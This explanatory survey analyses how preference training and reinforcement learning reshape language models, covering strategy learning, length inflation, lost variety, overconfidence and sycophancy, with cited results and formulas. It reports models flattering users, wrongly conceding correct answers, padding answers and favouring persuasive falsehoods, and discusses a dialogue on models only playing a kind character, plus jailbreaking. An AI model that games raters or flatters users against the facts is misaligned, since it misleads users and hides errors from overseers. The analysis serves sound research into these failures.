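Training doesn't have to impose one approach on every problem. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles gave a number and asked for the result of several operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the original number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The example answers showed one strategy or both, on puzzles of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then used puzzles of six to nine steps, with these results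 on new puzzles of that length:

| Strategies in the example answers | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, assigned at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model whose examples included both strategies learned which one suited each kind of puzzle, mostly within the first 40 training steps. The other models never learned the strategy missing from their examples, but training could still improve the one they had. The backward-only model's accuracy on puzzles that suited its strategy rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. Training on puzzles two to five steps long did not produce this improvement.

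Krishnamurthy and colleagues also linked puzzles together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five puzzles if the example answers included chains of two. It brought no improvement if they included only single puzzles, even though the model had the separate skills.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning had no complete solution to reward. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Qu fine-tuned three small models until they could perform either operation almost perfectly. None solved any of 150 new problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each.

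Reinforcement learning left two of these models at zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. Before the training, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave the training a few successes to reinforce. The other models needed examples first. After 100 examples of mixed sequences, Qwen3-1.7B solved the new problems in 6% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) rose from 18% to 48%, so the training also enabled it to solve problems that it had not solved in 64 attempts before.

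Testing component skills separately can be misleading. Some of Qu's models used an operation correctly inside complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Qu suggests also giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If the model succeeds much more often with those steps than without them, that would suggest it has the later skills but rarely reaches the point where it could use them.

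### Where new strategies appear

Chess lets researchers compare a model's probability for every legal move before and after training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on possible lines of play and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already favoured.

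Shen and colleagues describe correct moves that started with a probability below 5% as nearly absent. But a move with a probability of 4% has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples, so by that test the model could already produce it, though some of the moves may have been much rarer. Shen and colleagues also checked whether training had sharpened all of the model's preferences by the same amount. Uniform sharpening fitted the results only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening varied considerably between positions.

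Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give better evidence of new strategies in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a language of 20 symbols, in which fixed rules expand a symbol into a longer string or contract the string back. They pretrained a small model on random sequences of these steps, then rewarded it for contracting long strings to the right single symbol. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

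At each of the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the 16 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. With 16,384 failures per level, its average success rate there was very probably below 1 in 5,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It did so by merging several legal steps into one. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", "bae" can become "a" in a single step. Pretraining had contained no merged steps, but during reinforcement learning they became more common than ordinary contractions.

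The result partly depended on how the training used failures. For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues fine-tuned the same model only on its own successful answers. This version improved faster at first but soon stopped improving, and it produced many more shortcuts that broke the rules. Some successful answers contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and fine-tuning teaches the model to copy that step along with the rest of the answer. The reinforcement learning method compared successes with failures on the same problem, so it discouraged steps that were more common in the failures.

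A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems out of 40 at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although no example answer had contained it and no training problem had required it.

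Selection can produce solutions like these by first making their individual steps more likely. Suppose a hard problem needs four unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The whole solution then has a probability of one in a trillion, which is too unlikely to be sampled in practice. But easier problems may need only one of the steps, and training on them could raise each step's probability to one half. The four-step solution would then appear in about one attempt in 16, often enough for training to reinforce it directly. The reweighting formula doesn't account for this because it treats each prompt separately.

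This may also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new combinations. Their training problems were all chains of at least three parts, so the model had no easier chains to learn from first. In the invented language, 60% of the training problems needed no shortcuts, and others were only one step too long. The range of problems in the training data therefore strongly affects whether training goes beyond the complete solutions that the starting model can already produce.

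### What carries over to human preferences

These experiments all used verifiable rewards. Like those methods, RLHF can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so its results should also depend on the starting model. Selection alone can increase at least one behaviour, sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues showed with best-of-N sampling.

Other findings may not apply to RLHF, because a reward model can score one poor answer above another. In Qu's experiment every wrong answer earned zero, which is why two of the models learned nothing. With graded scores, training can improve a model gradually before it produces a fully successful answer. RLHF might therefore move a model further from its starting behaviour than these experiments suggest, although only towards answers the reward model scores highly.

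Raters also influence different behaviours, such as tone, length and how readily a model admits uncertainty. A starting model fine-tuned on example answers already varies in all of these, so simple amplification probably explains more of preference training than of training on hard mathematics. Amplification is also harder to measure in preference training, because pass@k needs a definition of success. A researcher studying condolence letters would have to decide how good a letter must be to count, and a different threshold could change the result.

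DPO can train a model on pairs of answers that another model wrote. This is more like training a model to imitate DeepSeek-R1 than like selecting among the model's own outputs. Companies also repeat preference training on each new version of a model, so an answer too rare to appear in the first round may become common enough for raters to see in a later one.

### Whether the change is superficial

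Zhou and colleagues went further in 2023 with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only picks a format and tone. Lambert rejects this in the lectures that accompany his textbook, citing how far later training has advanced. The merged steps in the invented language support him, since they are neither format nor tone. Even a change of format can matter a lot, as in *Echo Chamber*, where accuracy rose most while the model was settling on one format.

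The hypothesis is more plausible for preference training alone, because raters' choices carry little information. A full ranking of nine answers is one of 362,880 possible orders, or about 18.5 bits. The 33,000 or so rankings behind InstructGPT therefore contained at most about 76 kilobytes, the size of a long short story in plain text. They could not have taught the model many facts. But a little information can have a large effect if it changes something that influences every answer.

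### Selecting a character

One thing that might influence every answer is the kind of writer the model imitates. Pretraining text comes from teachers, salespeople, novelists and people arguing on forums, and a pretrained model can continue a text in the manner of any of them. On this view, preference training mainly selects a character, the helpful assistant, and makes it the default. To express this mathematically, we can divide the starting model's outputs by character, c:

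$$\pi_0(y\mid x)=\sum_c P_0(c\mid x)\,\pi_0(y\mid x,c)$$

Ideal reweighting then changes each character's share to

$$P^*(c\mid x)=\frac{P_0(c\mid x)\,W_c(x)}{Z(x)}$$

where W_c is the average weight, e^{βr}, of the answers that the character gives. Suppose a forum pedant supplies 75% of answers with an average weight of 1, a patient teacher 20% with a weight of 3, and a flatterer 5% with a weight of 6. After training, their shares are about 45%, 36% and 18%. The flatterer's share has more than tripled.

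This calculation would work for any way of dividing up the outputs. The claim about characters also requires the model to have learned something like a character that it uses across many prompts. That would be one way for a change learned on some prompts to spread to others. A trained model could have one default character or different ones for different subjects. The experiments on mathematics offer only an analogy for each possibility. In *Echo Chamber*, one format took over on all problems, while the model in *Select and Improve* learned to choose its strategy according to the puzzle.

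Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is about how much we can infer about a language model from the character it plays. Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, argues that a model can write a kind person's lines without being kind, just as an actress can play a drunk while sober. In his view, training selects whatever earns approval, and an internal model of a kind person is useful for that but need not control the whole system.

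Simplicia, the more hopeful of the two, replies that safety only requires the actress to stay in character. She also denies that current language models contain a separate agent that consults a model of a kind person. She says that if the comparison with an actress is right, it should predict some difference in behaviour. Doomimir answers that good behaviour in a small test proves little, because a con man may return five dollars to get people to trust him with more.

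They also discuss a game-playing program that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still went to the right. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels fixes this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure. In training, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Similarly, reward cannot favour one of two characters that give equally good answers to every training prompt but would behave differently elsewhere.

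### How close the KL penalty keeps the model

Simplicia's optimism depends partly on the idea that RLHF is a small addition to what a model learned in pretraining. The KL penalty appears to support this idea. For instance, a starting model would almost never threaten or bribe its raters, so the penalty for making such answers common would be relatively high.

However, the penalty depends on how rare a behaviour was before preference training, not on how harmful it is. The internet contains plenty of flattery, confident bluffing and impressive but useless references, so a model can learn to exploit raters' mistakes in these ways without moving far from its starting behaviour. This supports Doomimir's pessimism.

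The size of the penalty can be calculated. If a behaviour has a starting frequency of p, the smallest KL divergence that raises its frequency to q is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The table applies this to a behaviour that training raises to half of all answers, using InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02. The last two columns show how much higher the behaviour would have to score than the alternatives for ideal training to make it that common, and how often raters would prefer it given that difference in score.

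| Starting frequency | Penalty, in points of reward | Score advantage needed | Raters who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 0.22 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.45 | 0.92 | 72% |

At this setting, the penalty holds back rare behaviours more, but a clear preference among raters would overcome it in every row. If bribery stays rare, the more important reasons are probably that training never samples it and that raters would not be impressed by it.

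Experiments have found different effects of the penalty on variety. When Zhao and colleagues increased its weight from 0.001 to 0.01, their model kept some answers in ordinary language and its pass@64 stayed stable, with similar accuracy on a single attempt. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a weight of 0.001, accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower. The models and tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a penalty does not reliably preserve everything the starting model could do.

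According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now keep this penalty small and fixed or, in many recipes for training reasoning with verifiable rewards, omit it. Without the penalty, how far a model moves from its starting behaviour depends on the rewards, the choice of training problems, the size of each update and when the developers stop training.

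## What preference training amplifies and what it suppresses

Preference training changes many features of a model's answers at once, and raters wanted only some of the changes. A rater may choose an answer because of a feature, despite it, or without noticing it. The data record only which answer the rater chose, so they look the same in all three cases. Researchers tell the cases apart by varying one feature at a time, or by comparing the trained model's tendencies with the choices it learned from.

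### Following instructions and refusing requests

Raters wanted models to follow instructions, and training made them better at it. On tasks that should use only a supplied text, such as summarising it, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy from every stage of training. A version trained with example fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning scored 79% on prompts with checkable requirements, such as a set format. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scored 49%. Example fine-tuning probably accounts for part of this gap.

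Early preference training did not amplify refusals of harmful requests, because raters had not been asking for them. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT and GPT-3 to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The instructions to labellers put helpfulness first, so training amplified obedience, even to harmful requests.

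Developers who want refusals have to ask raters to reward them, and training can amplify refusal only if some of the answers being compared are refusals. The format of the comparison can also make harmful answers look acceptable. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and found that most comparison tasks have no option for "neither answer is good", so when both answers are harmful, one still counts as preferred.

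### How a slight preference for length grows

Answers usually get longer during preference training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in three sets of comparisons, using 7-billion-parameter models. Lengths in the table are in tokens.

| Comparisons | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of the score gain not due to length |
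|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on a website | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | Prompts written to produce better and worse answers | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column shows how much the score rose within each 20-token band of answer length. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all the gain came from moving to longer answers. The figure for Stack is higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

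Preference training can make answers longer even if no rater cares about length. Suppose raters judge only whether an answer includes a worked example. Half of the starting model's answers include one and average 150 tokens, while the rest average 90, so the overall average is 120. If the score reflected only the example, selection could raise the average to 150 but no further, because every answer would then include one.

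However, the reward model learns only from winners and losers, and the winners are longer. Length is much easier to detect than a useful example, so the reward model may learn to score length itself. Suppose its score rises by b points per token, and the starting model's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying that distribution by the exponential weight gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a higher mean:

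$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu+\beta\,b\,\sigma^2$$

If answers have a mean length of 120 tokens and a standard deviation of 40, and the score rises by one point for every 50 tokens, the new average is 120 + 32β tokens, or 152 at β = 1 and 216 at β = 3. Padding now raises the score too, and the average is higher than it would be if every answer had simply included an example.

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model predicted the raters' choices correctly just 61.5% of the time. On most comparisons it never became confident, and where it did, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when the raters had not.

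Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by their length. Language models acting as judges chose the resulting answers over the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF, and the other two datasets gave similar results. Any preference the judges had for length cannot fully explain this. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers were even longer than the trained model's but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptively instead.

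Preference training doesn't always make answers longer. On Stack, the researchers removed comparisons until longer answers had no advantage, then retrained the model. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same correction left a reward model that did little better than chance, perhaps because it had learned little apart from length.

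The training algorithm can also lengthen answers, independently of raters' preferences. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes how this happens in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Training can therefore lengthen wrong answers even when a program checks them instead of human raters.

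### Lists, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of an answer people prefer and which only raise its score from reward models. The researchers used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

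People preferred lists. The reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, and their rankings differed from the majority of people's on only about 15% of pairs. In the reward models' training data, raters had also chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with most people on over half of the pairs. When only one answer in the training data contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people liked it less, which suggests that the original raters were rewarding something that came with it, such as expertise. The reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'.

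Some of the rewritten answers were extreme, though. One used the phrases "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" to describe the benefits of exercise. People who reject that might accept a milder technical term, so the experiment may overstate how much people and reward models disagree about jargon in ordinary answers.

Raters may also respond to surface features without meaning to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people rely on such features under time pressure, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that they may unconsciously associate length with quality. But people can have good reasons to care about style. For example, a list of steps is easier to follow while cooking. *compar:IA* (2026), by the team behind the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference when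 users can ask anything.

### Why answers become more alike

A model may give one user an excellent story and the next user almost the same one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the same opening words. In each, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

Karouzos and colleagues measured this loss of variety by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and comparing the answers' meanings. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks. The Think models learned long reasoning from two other models' outputs, while the Instruct models learned from a wider range of examples.

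| Olmo 3 models | Example fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. DPO removed a lot from the Instruct models but little from the Think models, which had little left by then. Some of the preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, so the losses under DPO don't reflect human taste alone. Zhang and colleagues found that variety in poems by Tülu 3 70B fell sharply at both stages, from 45% on their scale in the pretrained model to 21% after example fine-tuning and 11% after DPO.

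A model's answers can look more varied than they are. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the final Think model, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was in mistakes. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. On prompts with checkable instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was in acceptable answers. A language model acting as judge chose the final models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that such judges favour text they can easily predict.

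Fine-tuning does not always make outputs too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, they can be more varied than the texts they should resemble. Preference training can narrow outputs for two further reasons.

**Concentration.** Strong selection turns a small majority among raters into a very large one among outputs, so it reduces variety even when every score is right. If a model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes and 55% of raters prefer the first, ideal training at β = 50 would make the first joke more than 20,000 times as likely as the second. Raters didn't ask for this loss of variety, since they only compare individual answers and can't reward a set of answers for being varied.

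**Familiar wording.** Raters may also favour text that is easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people tend to find easily processed statements truer and better. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In each pair, the answer that was more predictable to a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

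To see the effect on training, write the score as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, with α for the strength of the bonus:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Putting this into the reweighting formula gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

Suppose three equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Training without a familiarity bonus leaves these probabilities unchanged. With a bonus, if αβ = 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results to 66%, 24% and 11%. If αβ = 4, the probabilities become 92%, 7% and 1%. Among equally good answers, the familiarity bonus always favours the one the model already produced most often.

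Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model they use to measure predictability. But they fitted it to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 corresponds to an α of only about 0.003, which at β = 50 gives an exponent of 1.14. The extra 0.14 is still noticeable over a long text. If two answers are 200 tokens long and each token in the first is about 10% more probable than in the second, it multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 17. Even among equally correct answers, the more predictable ones may also be clearer, in which case raters had a good reason to prefer them.

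### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points.

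OpenAI observed in 2023 that RLHF had made GPT-4's calibration worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in open models with different kinds of preference training. On multiple-choice questions, these models had calibration errors of 14 to 20 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence, while pretrained models are typically well calibrated.

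Xiao and colleagues trace this overconfidence to the same concentration of probability that reduces variety. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being correct, the starting model gives it a matching probability of 60%, and 60% of raters prefer it. Ideal training raises the model's confidence in A to 69% at β = 1 and 92% at β = 5, although A's chance of being correct is still 60%. They argue that models learn from ordinary preference pairs to favour one answer, and carry this over to multiple-choice questions.

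Raters could not have judged calibration from single comparisons. An answer given with 90% confidence is either right or wrong, and raters would need to see many such answers to tell that 90% was too high.

Other kinds of training cause overconfidence too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more confident and worse calibrated during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no raters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, following work by Kalai and colleagues, that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. A developer who trains for high benchmark scores therefore also has a reason to reward guesses.

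These experiments measure the probabilities that a model assigns, which may not match how confident it sounds. Raters can judge wording directly, and their instructions affect how the model writes, as InstructGPT's hedging suggests. By contrast, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that a model may invent an answer because raters would mark it down for admitting that it didn't know. This is plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens. A confident tone is best seen as a result of particular instructions and raters, rather than something preference training automatically produces.

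### Whose opinions remain

Concentration also affects answers to questions on which people legitimately disagree. If a model is equally likely to defend either side of a moral question before training, and 60% of raters prefer answers that defend the first side, ideal training at β = 5 makes the model defend that side 88% of the time. The minority's view becomes rarer even though the raters only compared answers and never voted to suppress it.

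What most raters prefer may also differ from what most users prefer. Kirk and colleagues found that almost all the papers they reviewed on training language models with feedback used crowdworkers, and that at least 13 relied on the researchers themselves for some of the work. Most papers that aimed to align models with human values assumed those values were universal. González Barman and colleagues argue that raters' social and political backgrounds can significantly influence a model, and that a more diverse group would catch more errors and represent more people. They cite earlier findings that RLHF can make a model's political judgements less balanced, and that this appears to be linked to who the raters were.

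Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. Variety of meaning fell by 78% in the Think models, but their answers to the same prompt still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The Instruct models' answers agreed more often, so these models seem to have lost some of the disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which views had disappeared, or whether the contradictions in the Think models reflected different viewpoints or confusion.

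### Improbable answers are still possible

Reweighting can make an answer so improbable that no user ever sees it, but the model can still produce that answer when given a different prompt.

Zhang and colleagues show this by changing the prompt. They ask for five jokes and the probability of each, rather than one joke, and call this method verbalized sampling. It raised the variety of Tülu 3's poems after DPO from 11% to about 30%, or two thirds of the pretrained model's level, with no further training. When asked to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states came close to the states' frequencies in a large sample of web text.

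Part of the improvement comes from asking for several answers at once. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.8 out of 4 with the ordinary prompt, 2.9 when the prompt asked for several jokes, and 3.0 when it also asked for probabilities. For stories, asking for several stories made almost no difference, but also asking for probabilities raised the rating from 2.8 to 3.1.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot solve the problem alone. They stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, but this did not restore variety. They didn't ask for several answers at once, so their result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues. It does show that not every change in how people use a model restores variety.

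Preference training can make a model refuse a harmful request almost every time it is worded in the ordinary way, yet leave the model able to answer the same request worded differently. González Barman and colleagues note that RLHF does not protect models against jailbreaking, in which a user finds a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions.

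## Why training on approval can reduce accuracy

Preference training raises approval, meaning the chance that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. Approval and accuracy often go together, because people generally don't want to be misinformed, but raters can approve of a false claim if they like it or don't notice that it is false. The reward model only estimates what raters would choose, so training can also favour a false answer when the reward model wrongly predicts that raters would prefer it.

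### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic answer confirms the guess and gives a made-up reason for it.

A model can be warm without being sycophantic. It can thank a user for asking whether muscle turns into fat, acknowledge that many people believe it does, and still explain that it cannot. A model that has never learned this fact may answer yes whatever the user thinks, which is ignorance rather than sycophancy. To tell the two apart, researchers ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and check whether the answer changes.

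Agreement is also often appropriate. If a user prefers a blue kitchen to a green one, the model has nothing to correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judge the user's claim before the reply. They classify claims as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, with separate categories for religious beliefs and personal experiences. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. They count strong challenges to valid claims as a separate fault, because a model could avoid sycophancy by contradicting everyone, which would make it useless.

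Giving way to an objection is harder to classify, because the user may know better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. When five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta answered correctly, the researchers said the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and analysed poems under the wrong poet's name even though they could identify the right poet when asked. These models are now old, but the tests showed that the behaviour was not specific to one company or one kind of question.

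### What the preference data reward

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice when the others were equal. It correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

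No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

An answer with a 6-point advantage wins 56% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. If agreeing answers made up half of a model's outputs and had that advantage, ideal training at β = 5 would raise their share to 77%. But when the user is wrong, an answer that agrees loses the advantage of being truthful. The regression shows that raters rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, but not which they preferred when the two conflicted.

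Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined that conflict more directly in three datasets. A language model rated how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On two test sets, its judgments about inappropriate agreement matched human judgments 92% to 93% of the time. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

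| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

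In 40% to 70% of the comparisons in each dataset, the two answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters often chose the more agreeable answer because the user was right. When the user was wrong, the results varied a lot between datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured answers that endorsed an unsound moral claim, while the annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured answers that resisted one. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

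Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple account in which raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. The figures do weaken it as a description of raters, but a weak preference among raters can still have a large effect on a model. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers by a smaller margin, yet RLHF more than doubled the length of the model's answers.

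Rewarding agreement can also cause problems later, even when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may teach the reward model to associate agreement in general with reward. The model can detect agreement by comparing the answer with the prompt, but it needs to know the subject to tell whether the user was right. Similarly, with worked examples and length, the reward model learned the feature that was easier to detect.

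### Pleased or persuaded

Raters may choose a false answer because they want the user to feel supported, or because the answer convinces them. Sharma and colleagues studied the second possibility with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored persuasive falsehoods above corrections given without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above the falsehoods, but on the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each false answer as the best of 4,096 drafts and had not done the same for the corrections, so these figures describe very polished falsehoods rather than typical ones.

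Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the prompts and didn't necessarily hold the mistaken beliefs, so they had little reason to feel flattered. They also had no internet access. Their mistakes suggest that raters prefer some false answers because they cannot check them. Better information might reduce these mistakes, but it would not change a rater's wish to be supportive.

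### From raters' choices to the reward model

Shapira and colleagues work out when such choices produce a reward model that favours agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be an answer that agrees with it and C an answer that corrects it, each drawn from the starting model. Their measure of the raters' bias is the average log-odds that A wins:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{A,C}\left[\log\frac{P(A\text{ preferred to }C)}{P(C\text{ preferred to }A)}\right]$$

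If raters choose each answer half the time in every such pair, B is zero. If they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, B is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

The link to the reward model takes one step. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats C equal the difference in their scores, r(A) − r(C). Averaging over all the pairs gives

$$B(x)=\text{average score of agreeing answers}-\text{average score of corrections}$$

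A reward model that fits the raters perfectly therefore gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when B is positive. In that case, weak selection makes agreement more common, by the covariance rule from the account of reweighting. This can happen even if nobody intends it and no step from rating to behaviour malfunctions.

The bias is towards the user's view, whatever it is. Raters might reward agreement both with a user who says a policy has failed and with one who says it has succeeded. Using equal numbers of prompts from each side would not remove this bias, because the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in both cases.

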